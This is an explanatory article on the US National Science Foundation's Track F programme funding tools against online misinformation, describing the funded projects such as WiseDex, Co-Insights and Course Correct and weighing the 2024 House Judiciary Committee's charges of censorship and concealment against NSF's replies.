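# NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F: research on trust and authenticity online, and the censorship dispute

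## How NSF set up Track F, 2019 to 2022

Track F, formally "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems", was a funding track of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research. In 2021 NSF began paying twelve teams of academics, journalists, fact-checkers and community groups to plan tools and training to counter false and misleading content online. In 2022 it chose six of them for two more years of development. The two rounds were worth up to $39 million in total. In February 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government accused NSF of using this money to fund censorship by artificial intelligence and trying to hide it, which NSF denied. In April 2025 the agency stopped supporting research meant to combat misinformation and terminated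 hundreds of awards. Part of the dispute is about who chose the topic and what NSF asked applicants to build.

### NSF and the Convergence Accelerator

Congress created NSF in 1950 "to promote the progress of science". The agency funds universities and other organisations and runs no laboratories itself. NSF (2021) reported receiving about 55,000 proposals a year and funding about 11,000, which it chooses by merit review. A programme officer, normally a scientist or engineer, sends each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten, who judge it on intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what good it could do society). The officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director, and a separate grants office issues the award. Merit review determines which proposals win within a topic, but does not settle whether NSF should have picked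 that topic.

NSF started the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 to turn research into usable products within about three years. "Convergence" is NSF's word for merging methods from distant disciplines. *NSF Convergence Accelerator* (Maughan, 2019), a set of slides by the programme's head, described time-limited "tracks" in which teams both cooperate and compete, and which are managed more closely than is usual at NSF. NSF took the pilot tracks, on open data networks and the future of work, from its existing list of "Big Ideas" and supported 43 teams through them.

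After the pilot, NSF asked the public for topic ideas each year and paid for workshops to develop some of them. In *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshops*, the Future of Privacy Forum told participants in one series that NSF wanted "crisp" reports straight after each meeting, with everything it needed to decide on a track. According to Maughan's slides, a topic had to address a national-scale problem, suit several disciplines and partnerships with industry, and be very likely to produce something of benefit to society within a short time. NSF then published a solicitation, the formal call for proposals.

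Winners of that call entered Phase 1, which gave each team up to $750,000 over twelve months. For nine of those months, coaches trained the teams in what NSF called an innovation curriculum, which covered finding out what prospective users need, designing around it, working across disciplines and pitching. The teams also recruited partners and built an early prototype. In the last three months they competed for Phase 2. Each team's written proposal went through ordinary merit review. A team member then gave a ten-minute pitch to a panel of academics, business people and others, and took questions. At a public Expo, companies, foundations and other agencies could register an interest in supporting a project. NSF could take this interest into account but did not require it. As the Science Societies note in *National Science Foundation's Convergence Accelerator*, teams had to share expertise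 and resources with their competitors throughout.

In Phase 2, a team could request up to $5 million over 24 months, with at most $3 million for the first year. NSF staff were to meet each team about four times that year. A review panel would then assess the team's progress, and NSF would fund a second year only if the team had kept to its milestones. Teams also had to plan how to sustain their products without federal money. This is much more supervision than an ordinary research grant involves, and it gives some support to the later complaint that NSF was more than a distant funder. But the planned supervision covered milestones and deliverables, not which posts or claims a finished tool would flag.

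### From a request for topics to the solicitation

Track F went through this process from the start. In March 2020 NSF published an open letter asking for topics for the 2021 round. Respondents had to describe the need, the evidence that researchers were ready, the likely partners, what a group of teams could deliver in two years and what difference it might make in ten. The letter did not specify a subject or mention misinformation. NSF also offered to consider proposals for workshops with budgets under $100,000, if the organisers could hold them by 16 October 2020.

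On 25 September and 9 October, the Harris Cyber Policy Initiative at the University of Chicago held the workshop that led to Track F. The workshop's report, *Inauthentic Behavior in Online & Digital Systems* (2020), took as its subject "inauthentic behaviour", a term the organisers traced to Facebook in 2016. It means fake, manipulative engagement, such as a network of false accounts posing as ordinary citizens. The definition covers conduct regardless of content, so a track based on it would have raised fewer questions about speech. By the end of the report, however, the organisers were writing about misinformation and falsehoods in general.

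They proposed education programmes, tools for users (such as a browser plug-in to check sources) and tools for platforms. The most far-reaching proposals were for platforms, which might add steps that slow down sharing, certify trusted users, or weigh engagement by a user's reputation for spotting fakery. News outlets might give less weight to "more gullible users". The organisers also warned that people often take the removal of messages for political bias, that over-regulation could restrict free speech, and that skilled manipulators soon learn to evade detection software. They suggested two groups that could help balance free expression against removal: Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties around the world, and Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

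All of this happened under the first Trump administration, so the idea did not originate in the Biden White House. NSF published the solicitation, NSF 21-572, on 18 March 2021, eight weeks after President Biden took office. It made the final choice at some point between the workshop and the solicitation, so the decision could have come under either administration. In slides on the programme's timeline, NSF wrote that it had selected the 2021 topics on "community readiness and Administration priorities", but did not name the administration.

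In the solicitation NSF paired Track F with Track E, on the ocean economy. It wanted prototypes and teaching materials that would increase "citizen trust in public information of all sorts", with health, climate and news as its examples. Projects were to address trust and authenticity, including "predicting, preventing, detecting, correcting, and mitigating the spread of inaccurate information" that does harm. Its sample topics included:

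- software with which platforms could detect signs of misinformation and inauthenticity;
- alerts to warn the public of misinformation campaigns;
- services standing between platform and reader that would verify content and rate the general trustworthiness of sources;
- training for schoolchildren and adults;
- policies for organisations and communities.

NSF told applicants to identify which groups they meant to serve, since populations might differ in their standards of trust and their vulnerability to disinformation. It also required every project to have a plan for involving under-represented groups. NSF wrote that democratic societies must teach respect for "both accurate information and freedom of expression", but it did not tell applicants how to reconcile the two. In a notice advertising the call, NSF quoted Arthur Lupia, then head of its social science directorate, who called the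 mass spread of false information "one of the defining scientific challenges of our time".

NSF left several contested terms undefined in its description of Track F and asked projects to define their own concepts. *Misinformation* usually means false content, whatever the sharer's motive, though a workshop notice carried by the Social Science Research Council defines it more broadly as "false or misleading information presented as fact regardless of intent". *Disinformation* is false content spread to deceive. *Malinformation* is true content used misleadingly or to do harm. It is the most disputed of the three terms because a policy against it reaches accurate statements. The other two are also difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what is false, and on unsettled political or medical questions that judgment may be partisan or turn out to be wrong.

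*Content moderation* means a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what its users post. Track F's scope clearly included it. The University of Michigan School of Information wrote in *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* (2021) that one winning team aimed for moderation judgments that the public would accept as legitimate, whatever its politics. It is therefore wrong to defend the track by denying any link to moderation. But this link does not show that NSF moderated anything, since under the solicitation platforms would remain free to adopt or ignore a tool for making such judgments.

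### What Congress had directed

After the House began asking about Track F, NSF answered in June 2023 that Congress had directed it to support such work. It cited one statute and two explanatory statements, which accompany appropriations acts and set out how legislators expect agencies to use the money. Given their dates, not all three could have prompted the track.

The statute is the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act. Generative adversarial networks are pairs of AI models trained against each other, at the time a leading way of making fake images and video. President Trump signed the Act on 23 December 2020, twelve weeks before the solicitation and well before either round of awards, so it could have authorised the whole track. The idea for the track must have come from elsewhere, because the Chicago workshop took place before the Act was signed. In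 the Act, Congress told NSF to support competitive, merit-reviewed research on manipulated or synthesised content and on the authenticity of information, and mentioned social and behavioural research and public education as well as forensic software. Track F's work on authenticity and media literacy fits the Act well, but projects on ordinary false claims that people type themselves fit it less closely, because they need not involve manipulated media.

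The explanatory statement for 2022 accompanied an appropriations act that became law on 15 March 2022, when the solicitation was a year old and the Phase 1 teams were six months into their work. Phase 2 proposals were not due until 25 May, so the statement could be relevant to the second round of awards but not the first. The 2023 statement accompanied an act of 29 December 2022, after NSF had chosen all the teams for both rounds. At most, it could support the decision to fund a second year of Phase 2.

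Of the three, only the IOGAN Act could have authorised the track at its launch. This only partly weakens NSF's answer, because the agency's founding statute lets it support research in all fields of science and engineering without a specific instruction for each topic.

### The teams and the money

In September 2021 NSF announced the Phase 1 winners and listed all twelve Track F projects. The University of Washington led two of them, one from its Information School and one from its Applied Physics Laboratory, according to the university's *Three UW teams awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grants for misinformation, ocean projects* (2021). The table shortens the project titles, and the amounts are maximums.

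| Lead institution | Phase 1 project | Phase 1, up to | Phase 2 project and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| University at Buffalo | A disinformation range for user awareness | $750,000 | Deception Awareness and Resilience Training, $5 million |
| George Washington University | Misinformation-driven abuse and harassment | $750,000 | Expert Voices Together, $5 million |
| Hacks/Hackers | Analysis and Response for Trust Tool | $750,000 | Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust, $5 million |
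| Meedan | FACT-CHAMP | $750,000 | Co-Insights, $5 million |
| University of Washington | Co-designing for Trust | $750,000 | Co-Designing for Trust, $5 million |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | Large-scale identification for fact-checkers | $750,000 | Course Correct, $5 million |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Scaling existing educational programmes | $750,000 | – |
| Ohio State University | Sensemaking tools for crises | $750,000 | – |
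| Temple University | Mapping the life cycle of local journalism | $750,000 | – |
| University of California, Irvine | Observatory of financial misinformation | $750,000 | – |
| University of Michigan | Misinformation Judgments with Public Legitimacy | $750,000 | – |
| University of Washington | Verified Information Exchange | $750,000 | – |
| **Total** | | **$9 million** | **$30 million** |

In the first round, NSF announced $21 million for 28 teams on two tracks, or $750,000 per team. Sixteen teams worked on the oceans in Track E, and the other twelve, in Track F, received $9 million. The February 2024 House staff report misread the $21 million as Track F's alone. In the second round, each track had six teams and $30 million. NSF issued a press release for Track E but not for Track F, and this became part of the charge that it had concealed the program.

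The $39 million total also adds up maximum award amounts, not money that NSF had obligated, meaning legally committed. Under the solicitation, a Phase 2 team initially received only one year of funding. The University of Washington Information School announced a $5 million grant in *'Co-Designing for Trust' team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022), while NSF's letter to the House listed $2.6 million for the same project. The lower figure would fit a first-year instalment.

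Not all the awards were grants. The government uses a grant to support a recipient's own project, a cooperative agreement to do so with substantial involvement by the agency, and a contract to buy goods or services. NSF planned to use grants for Phase 1 and cooperative agreements for Phase 2. It also opened a parallel route, a Broad Agency Announcement, mainly for companies. Its guidance to non-profits was inconsistent. In the solicitation, NSF told them to apply for grants, but *New NSF Convergence Accelerator Themes* (Wright, 2021), a notice for computer scientists, pointed them to the parallel route, as did slides for prospective applicants (NSF, 2022).

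NSF did not divide award types neatly between universities and other recipients. According to NSF's project sheet for *Co-Insights*, Meedan, a technology non-profit, held a research and development contract dated 15 September 2021. So did the University of Washington for its second project, according to NSF's sheet on the *Verified Information Exchange*. The Meedan sheet describes a Phase 2 award but gives the 2021 contract date, which suggests that NSF extended the original contract rather than signing a new cooperative agreement.

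## What the funded teams built, 2021 to 2025

The twelve projects varied widely in how directly they related to platforms' decisions to take down posts. A University of Michigan team designed WiseDex to help platforms enforce their rules against misinformation. Other teams taught library patrons to judge what they read online, or older people to recognise scams. NSF turned WiseDex down for Phase 2, so most of the money went to projects further from content moderation.

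### WiseDex: from a platform's policy to searchable claims

WiseDex began as the Michigan project on misinformation judgments with public legitimacy. The team first planned to have juries of ordinary people judge sample posts. According to the University of Washington, a partner in the project, the team would then use these judged posts, called "golden sets", to train a service to predict a jury's decisions. The team changed its plan after interviewing 19 people, 11 of them associated with technology platforms. It learned that the platforms cared less about public legitimacy than about catching new claims sooner and enforcing their rules better in languages other than English.

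The team's Phase 2 proposal, WiseDex's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, describes the new design most fully. Most large platforms have a general rule against harmfully misleading posts, but it is hard to apply to millions of posts. A general detection model set to catch most violations also flags more innocent posts than reviewers can handle. Keyword searches work better, but the trust and safety staff who enforce a platform's rules run them on only a few topics and rarely in other languages. WiseDex would supply ready-made searches for hundreds of specific claims, each with its own "claim profile".

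The team's running example was the false claim that COVID vaccines suppress the immune response. In the first stage, the project would collect published fact-checks, posts that users or reviewers had flagged, and posts that paid online workers had found, any of which might contain a new claim. Here it might gather a Reuters fact-check and some posts about vaccines having "negative efficacy". In the second stage, a more experienced worker, using software that groups similar posts, would put the shared claim into words and look for posts that made the claim without breaking the policy, because such exceptions would mean the wording was too broad.

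An expert would then assemble a "casebook" of arguments and evidence. In a pilot, an epidemiologist argued that vaccines do not suppress the immune system the way chemotherapy does, and that immune response improves for at least several months after vaccination. A jury of laypeople would discuss the casebook, decide whether the claim was misleading and score its potential harm from 1 to 100. On a topic that divides the parties, the jury would include Republicans and Democrats. Finally, workers and software would produce search terms in several languages, along with sample posts, each with an explanation of why it did or did not match the claim.

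A platform could run those searches and send the results to its reviewers. The team accepted search terms for which as few as 10% of the retrieved posts matched the claim, so reviewers might have to sort through nine unrelated posts for every match. An assistant tool would show the reviewer the likely claim next to the post, and the reviewer would decide whether the post made it. The platform would then choose how to respond, so the same match might lead to a label on Twitter, removal on another platform and nothing on a third. Under its published rules at the time, Twitter labeled posts that misrepresented the protective effect of vaccines, the category that best fits this claim, and reserved removal for other categories, such as allegations of a deliberate conspiracy.

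WiseDex would have decided which claims were false and harmful, though platforms would have kept the final decision on posts. Reviewers would have judged only whether a post made one of those claims, not whether the claim was true. The team also planned a second service that would take in posts directly and return likely matches with confidence scores, which a platform could have acted on automatically, without human review.

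The WiseDex team also wanted to publish report cards on how much violating content each platform labelled or removed, and how quickly, which could have put pressure on platforms that did little. In its public summary, WiseDex welcomed inquiries from government agencies that had come across claims it should profile, so an agency could have influenced which claims the project examined, though a jury would still have judged them. Casebooks would be public, and anyone with new evidence could appeal. A new jury would then reconsider the claim unless a panel found the appeal frivolous.

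In Phase 1, the team tested parts of this process. Six epidemiologists took an average of 49 minutes each to assemble a casebook. Online workers devised searches for six claims in ten languages. For some searches, 15–60% of the tweets retrieved were directly related to the claim. The team also ran two online surveys, with 676 and 660 participants chosen to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants considered lay juries less legitimate than expert panels if the jurors had no qualifications and did not confer. They considered lay juries that had some relevant knowledge and could discuss the content about as legitimate as panels of experts who had not conferred. Republicans trusted every type of jury less than Democrats did, and clearly preferred juries drawn from both parties. The proposal contains no effect sizes for these comparisons.

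These pilots could not show whether the full system would flag the right posts or reduce the spread of false claims. Six potential customers, including two very large platforms, had expressed interest in trying the reviewer tool, but the team reported no live use. It planned to profile 400 claims in the first year of Phase 2 and another 1,000 in the second. NSF declined to fund Phase 2, and the project ended in 2023, according to WiseDex's archived website, *Enabling fast, comprehensive misinformation enforcement*. The team did not give NSF's reasons there, so the refusal is not evidence that the agency objected to a moderation tool.

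### Co-Insights: tiplines and web monitoring

Meedan, which makes software for fact-checkers, received Phase 2 funding. Its project, Co-Insights, was originally called FACT CHAMP. Meedan's *FACT CHAMP* expands the name as collaboration tools for "Combating Hate, Abuse, and Misinformation with Minority-led Partnerships". The first intended users were Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities. In its award abstract, the National Science Foundation said existing efforts served these communities poorly because they speak many languages and often use alternative platforms.

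The project's main tool was the tipline, a messaging account to which people forward doubtful content. Meedan's *Co·Insights wins $5m from the National Science Foundation* said that users would get back fact-checks, explanations of the context or media literacy materials. Claim-matching software makes this practical on a large scale. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for fact-checked claims with similar numbers, so two people can word a rumour differently and still receive the same fact-check. If nothing matches, a fact-checker can decide whether the message is worth investigating. The partners included FactCheck.org and several groups that work with particular communities, such as Viet Fact Check and DesiFacts.

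Meedan also planned to crawl websites and other online sources aimed at these communities. Software would detect controversial material and group similar claims, so that community leaders and fact-checkers could see which stories were spreading and prepare explanations for each group of claims before the next version appeared. This saves work but makes the target less precise. NSF's abstract included "persistent stereotypes" and misleading narratives, which are harder to rate true or false than a single factual claim.

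Fact-checkers and community leaders would choose what to answer, leaving readers to decide what to believe. Meedan did not describe removing posts as one of the steps. *After Trump’s Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, reports that a Meedan representative later said the tools were opt-in and only provided additional information. That fairly describes the tiplines, but people whose posts Meedan crawled would not have opted in. Meedan was also a partner in the WiseDex proposal, under which fact-checking organisations could have chosen to share tips from their Meedan tiplines with the claims database. That plan lost its funding along with WiseDex.

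The representative told the magazine that the project had published peer-reviewed research on content targeting communities online. In its announcements, Meedan gave no figures on how accurately the software matched claims or whether the replies changed people's beliefs.

### Course Correct: finding an audience for a correction

The University of Wisconsin–Madison built Course Correct to help journalists choose which false claims to answer and get corrections to the people who saw them. In Phase 1, the researchers set out to compare ways of correcting false claims about COVID-19 and the 2020 election on social media, according to the university's *Researchers Win Grant to Combat Misinformation About COVID and the 2020 Election*. They later extended the work to food safety.

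The tool is a dashboard that uses social media data to show which false claims are gaining attention. It maps the network around a claim, with the accounts that created it in red, those that shared it in yellow and the people exposed to it in green. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Team receives $5 million award to continue research on misinformation correction* gives as one example the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. Journalists told the researchers that such maps, with a score for the claim's impact, helped them choose what to fact-check.

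The journalist then writes corrections and runs an A/B test, showing different versions to different groups to measure which works better. Through the dashboard, the journalist can also pay to show the correction as sponsored content to people the network map identifies as at risk. The original post stays up. The approach relies on "observational correction", in which people revise their own beliefs after seeing someone else corrected.

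Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group critical of the award, cited NSF's grant document in reporting that the team would focus on people who spread misinformation, not those who produce it. A map of such accounts could help a platform decide whom to restrict, but the university described using it only to choose and target corrections. This makes Course Correct closer to an advertising campaign than to moderation. It still raises a question about speech, because a federal grant would help journalists direct messages at people based on what they had seen.

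The university called its early tests of corrections "promising" and published a chart showing fewer misperceptions on several issues, but the announcement did not include sample sizes or effect sizes. For Phase 2, the researchers planned randomised trials with journalists. They then planned to introduce the tool to the 135 signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations.

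### ARTT: help with writing a reply

The Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust (ARTT) is for people who want to respond to doubtful claims themselves. The journalism and technology non-profit Hacks/Hackers (2022) led the project with the University of Washington and chose vaccine efficacy as the first topic. It recruited health communicators, educators and active members of online communities to help finish the design. The central tool, the ARTT Guide, addresses what to say and how to say it.

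A user pastes in some text, a link to an article or a social media post. According to the ARTT user manual, the tool then runs whichever checks apply and shows the results as a set of cards:

- ratings of a news outlet's bias and credibility from the website Media Bias/Fact Check;
- a score for emotional tone, from −1 to +1;
- an algorithm's rating of journalistic quality, from 1 to 5;
- an estimate of whether a Twitter account is a bot;
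- existing fact-checks found through Google;
- for Wikipedia articles, an assessment of the page's quality;
- an experimental warning if the content urges people to act or targets children.

The manual advises treating these results as different views of the content, not as a verdict on whether it is good or bad.

The user next picks a type of response. Someone whose friend has shared a false vaccine claim might correct the friend, acknowledge the friend's worry, try to see the friend's side or offer to check the source together. The tool provides tips for each approach, with sample replies and templates. An experimental feature marks the tips that seem most relevant. The user writes the reply, copies it and posts it by hand.

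In this version, AI and other automated methods mainly analyse the content and suggest tips, and the replies it offers are stored examples that the team reviews. The team apparently tried generated text too, since The Federalist described a video in which a University of Washington researcher showed a chatbot responding differently as a Republican or a Democrat. The tool's directory of vaccine information contains only sources that the team has reviewed, so the tool is not neutral about evidence, but it gives users no control over other people's posts.

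The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran an evaluation of the tool. Shen (2023) described it to immunisation groups in *Evaluation of The ARTT Tool Guide*, before the evaluation's planned launch in July 2023. Participants would complete a survey, use the tool for four weeks and then complete a second survey, and some would join focus groups. The researchers wanted to learn whether the tool was usable, led to positive engagement and produced credible messages. Shen's slides mention no comparison group, and without one it would be difficult to attribute any change to the tool. No results appear to have been published.

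### Search Lit and the other projects

Search Lit, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was for people checking information themselves. Library Journal's *NSF-Funded Team to Develop Community-Specific Information Literacy Tools* traced it to research by Sam Wineburg of Stanford University on *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about whoever is behind it. Wineburg found that professional fact-checkers did this quickly, whereas students and even historians tended to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance, which can easily mislead when a site is polished.

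According to MIT News, strong evidence already showed that students could learn to search effectively, and Search Lit's task was to adapt the lessons for people outside formal education. Adults outside the classroom may have less time and less reason to practise, so results from students do not show whether the lessons would work for them.

Three Phase 2 projects also focused on education or support. Co-Designing for Trust worked with Black-led organisations, rural librarians and teachers, mainly in Texas and Washington state. After a series of workshops, the University of Washington Information School reported that these partners wanted to design lessons themselves, so the team planned an online platform for making local digital literacy materials. The University at Buffalo's *Deception Awareness and Resilience Training* describes a project of the same name (DART) that develops games to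 teach older adults to recognise scams. George Washington University's Expert Voices Together is a rapid-response system for journalists and researchers who face online abuse.

The remaining Phase 1 projects did not get beyond the planning round. Ohio State University studied how AI could separate credible from less credible information in an emergency, which a spokesman described as research to aid first responders. Temple University's CommuniTies was meant to help journalists avoid polarising or misleading coverage, and the University of California, Irvine planned an observatory of financial misinformation. The face-verification company iProov joined a project to develop a way for people to verify where information came from (iProov, 2021). This appears to be the University of Washington's second project, later called TrustFinder.

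### Latest known status

Most of the later information comes from answers that project representatives and university spokespeople gave The Federalist in April 2025. The magazine called the tools "censorship programs", but the answers are the institutions' own. HigherGov, which compiles federal award data, lists the Co-Designing for Trust award as reportedly terminated. The other two sources, the University at Buffalo's DART page and CoLab's *Discourse Labs*, are undated. *Discourse Labs* lists ARTT as a tool that its software developer still supports.

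| Tool | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| WiseDex | Concluded in 2023; inactive in April 2025 |
| Co-Insights | Concluded after running from 2021 to 2024 |
| Course Correct | Renamed Chime In by early 2024; in April 2025 the university said that NSF was funding it and that it avoided content moderation |
| ARTT | NSF funding ran from 2021 to 2024; now part of Discourse Labs, a non-profit that the team spun off in 2024 |
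| Search Lit | No status known after Phase 1 |
| Co-Designing for Trust | Winding down in April 2025; award reportedly terminated |
| Expert Voices Together | Hosted since 2025 by Right To Be, an anti-harassment non-profit, which said that George Washington University still directed it |
| DART | Seeking volunteers aged 60 or over, or people who work with older adults, to test its games (undated) |
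| TrustFinder | Inactive; did not advance beyond planning |

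## The censorship charge and the replies, 2021 to 2024

The charge that Track F paid for censorship began in the conservative press. Campus Reform, a news site about universities, published articles on the awards in autumn 2021, soon after NSF announced them. In May 2023 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee, asked NSF for documents. NSF answered in June that Congress had directed it to support such research.

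That August, Jordan also wrote to Mike Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on Course Correct, and subpoenaed him in September, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead*. In the letter, Jordan compared the programme to other agencies' use of grants to "outsource censorship to third parties".

Committee staff released their report on 6 February 2024, and the Select Subcommittee held a hearing on it the same day. Within hours, Jordan also subpoenaed NSF. He told its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that the agency "has not produced the highest priority documents", as the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reported.

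*Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), a House Judiciary Committee transcript, contains the fullest spoken version of the case against NSF but little in the agency's defence. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had given her side little notice and had not told them the topic. Democrats used much of their time to discuss Donald Trump's plans for a second term. Their witness, Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had done only a "quick review" of the report.

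Staff based most of their case on four of the twelve projects. The Washington Times (2024) put the awards to three universities and a software company at $13 million, out of nearly $40 million for the track. That matches the combined maximum awards for Michigan, MIT, Wisconsin and Meedan. The most damaging quotations came from Michigan and MIT, whose projects did not advance past the $750,000 planning round.

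### Whether the tools censor

Jordan's main evidence was the speaker's notes from the Michigan team's first presentation to NSF about WiseDex, the team's service for finding posts that made claims a jury had judged misleading. According to the notes, the service would help platforms that wanted an outsider to make hard judgments, by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that the researchers had openly asked for taxpayers' money to censor American speech.

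The quotation is a problem for the claim that the track had nothing to do with censorship, because the team itself chose the word. But in the notes, the responsibility starts with the platforms, which were already removing posts and struggled to decide which ones. WiseDex offered to take over part of that decision. The team's later proposal fits this reading, since it left the decision on each post to the platform.

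NSF therefore paid to plan a moderation aid that its designers expected some platforms to use for removing posts. Neither the Michigan team nor NSF would have removed anything, but a jury's mistake could still have led a platform to remove an accurate post, and a shared service could have spread that mistake to every platform that used it. This risk is a stronger objection to WiseDex than the team's choice of word.

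The case against Meedan rested on its slides and an email. At the hearing, Representative Kelly Armstrong said Meedan had told NSF it would use its relationships with social media companies to identify misinformation and make people less susceptible to it. Katelynn Richardson, who had reported on the awards for the Daily Caller News Foundation, testified that Meedan's algorithms would scan "millions of posts" and match them to "misinformation narratives". In the email, a Meedan researcher described a "dream world" in which platforms would save the content they took down so researchers could use it to build automated detection.

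Software trained on removed posts would learn the platforms' past judgments, including the bad ones, and could help them remove similar posts faster. The email is good evidence that someone at Meedan wanted this, but weak evidence about Co-Insights, the tipline and monitoring project that NSF funded, because the project's deliverables did not include a wish about what platforms might one day share. Still, Meedan works with platforms and collects posts on a large scale, so it is hard to describe the company as only a publisher of fact-checks.

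In the shortest reply, Wagner said that Course Correct "censors exactly no one", according to The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*. He was right if Course Correct worked as his university described, because the original post would stay up. As part of her criticism, Richardson pointed out that the project listed "vaccine hesitancy" and "electoral skepticism" as areas of interest. These are attitudes, and a person can hold either without believing anything false. A federally funded campaign to change them could be objectionable even if no posts were removed, but "propaganda", the other word in the committee's charge, would describe that objection better than "censorship".

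Jordan also quoted a proposal in which researchers called reactive content moderation "too slow and ineffective", and told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that AI able to censor "in real time and at scale" should scare everyone. Representative Thomas Massie, who attributed the idea to MIT, his old university, imagined a keyboard that would stop people from typing forbidden words. But MIT's project, Search Lit, taught people how to check sources, and the "proactive suite of human technologies" that its team proposed in place of slow moderation was a set of lessons. The committee's members presented an argument for relying less on moderation as a plan to increase it.

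### The MIT proposal and the people it described

The MIT text was also the basis for the charge that NSF's researchers held ordinary Americans in contempt. The team wrote that broad sections of the public could not sort truth from fiction online. It wanted to help "rural and indigenous communities, military veterans, older adults, and military families", whom it considered especially susceptible to misinformation campaigns. Another passage described people who hold "the Bible and the Constitution as sacred" and prefer reading primary sources to relying on expert consensus.

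These descriptions grew harsher as politicians and newspapers repeated them. Jordan told the hearing that the researchers thought older people, veterans and residents of "flyover country" were "too stupid to know what's true". Armstrong said the team believed conservatives, minorities and veterans were "uniquely incapable" of judging content online. *Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a press article that the House Judiciary Committee reposted on its site, said researchers had emailed each other that Americans could not tell fact from fiction, but Armstrong had quoted that statement from the funding proposal.

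The list of groups does not follow party lines. It includes Indigenous communities, and older people and veterans vote for both parties. Saying that a group is often targeted with deception, or has had little training in spotting it, is different from calling its members stupid. Public agencies say similar things when they warn pensioners about telephone fraud.

The passage on the Bible and the Constitution is about conservative readers whom researchers had studied. In the longer text that committee staff reproduced in Appendix D of their report, the MIT team gave these readers some credit for checking news coverage against original documents. The team was concerned with a method of checking information and did not propose to suppress anyone's religious or constitutional beliefs.

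The full text supports one part of the complaint, that the team treated reliance on expert consensus as the better habit and distrust of it as something to address. Representative Matt Gaetz made this point when he argued that people who revere the two texts "might not rely on" experts, and that the researchers saw this as a defect. A reader who thinks experts misjudged important questions during the pandemic could reasonably object to paying for lessons that favor reliance on expert consensus. But Gaetz went much further when he said that the grant's purpose was to "target" people who revere the texts. Jordan attributed the passage to "the National Science Foundation", although the applicants wrote it and an agency does not adopt every sentence in a proposal by funding it.

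Eisen answered Gaetz with "No, sir" and asked him to consider the full documents, but did not read out the passage that would have helped him. He also brought up the testimony of Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher, and Gaetz correctly replied that she had worked on a different grant.

### What NSF tried to keep out of view

The concealment charge has better support, because much of the evidence is NSF's own correspondence. After Richardson sent questions about the 2021 awards, officials drew up a media strategy that included advice to teams to stress the "pro-democracy" nature of their work. Jordan said NSF also tracked critical coverage, including an article by Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. Press offices routinely monitor coverage and suggest phrases, so neither step proves that NSF had something to hide. But Richardson told the House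 Judiciary Committee that she had asked only basic questions about what the grants were, and reporters have reason to be suspicious when an agency answers such questions with a slogan.

A draft of the media guidance went further and listed outlets to avoid. Paul Resnick, the Michigan professor who led WiseDex, the project most often accused of censorship, objected, and the list was removed. Jordan accurately said that NSF had "considered blacklisting" conservative media, and the draft shows that a public agency's programme came close to sorting the press by its politics. The Washington Times wrote that NSF had shunned two conservative outlets, the Daily Caller and Just the News. The withdrawn draft does not prove that officials did so, though they could have ignored reporters without a written list.

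NSF may have left Track F out of its 2022 press release on the Phase 2 awards to avoid more hostile articles. The omission made the programme less conspicuous, but it cannot have been meant to hide the awards altogether, because NSF posted an award notice for them, and Meedan and the universities of Wisconsin and Washington announced theirs with some pride.

When Richardson wrote about the Phase 2 projects in early 2023, officials privately considered taking videos about the projects off YouTube. This is harder to excuse, because the videos were public explanations of publicly funded work and would have been removed because a journalist had noticed them. The emails that reveal the plan do not show that the videos contained anything incriminating, and the teams had put their aims in writing elsewhere.

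NSF had given the committee only 294 pages by the time of the report, about nine months after Jordan's request. That is few for a programme of this size, and it makes his complaint of delay credible. But the page count does not show what the missing documents contained, or whether officials withheld them to protect the programme or were slow for more ordinary reasons.

Richardson asked how anyone could trust the projects NSF backed to decide which information was authoritative if the agency's impulse was to hide information. This is a fair question about NSF's judgment, but it has less bearing on the tools, which other people designed and which work the same way regardless of what a press officer wrote in an email.

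### Public money, private tools and the First Amendment

The committee's members also argued that the funding was unconstitutional, or close to it. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and it protects much false speech. A federal order to delete mistaken posts about vaccines would therefore almost certainly be unlawful, though a platform may choose to delete them. Gaetz described Track F as a way around this restriction. By his account, NSF gave money to universities, which built censorship tools, and technology companies relied on the tools while staying at "arm's length" from the censorship. Turley has called such arrangements "censorship by surrogate". On this view, the government should not be able to pay others to silence people when it cannot do so directly.

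Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- NSF spent public money to develop a tool that identifies false or misleading speech.
- A platform adopted the tool.
- The platform removed or demoted lawful posts because of it.
- The law treats the platform's decision as the government's own.

NSF's spending is not in dispute. The censorship charge has a serious gap, which is the lack of evidence that a platform adopted the tools. The WiseDex team reported no live use, and the Phase 2 tools were mainly for users other than platforms. Without adoption, the tools led to no removals that could be attributed to anyone.

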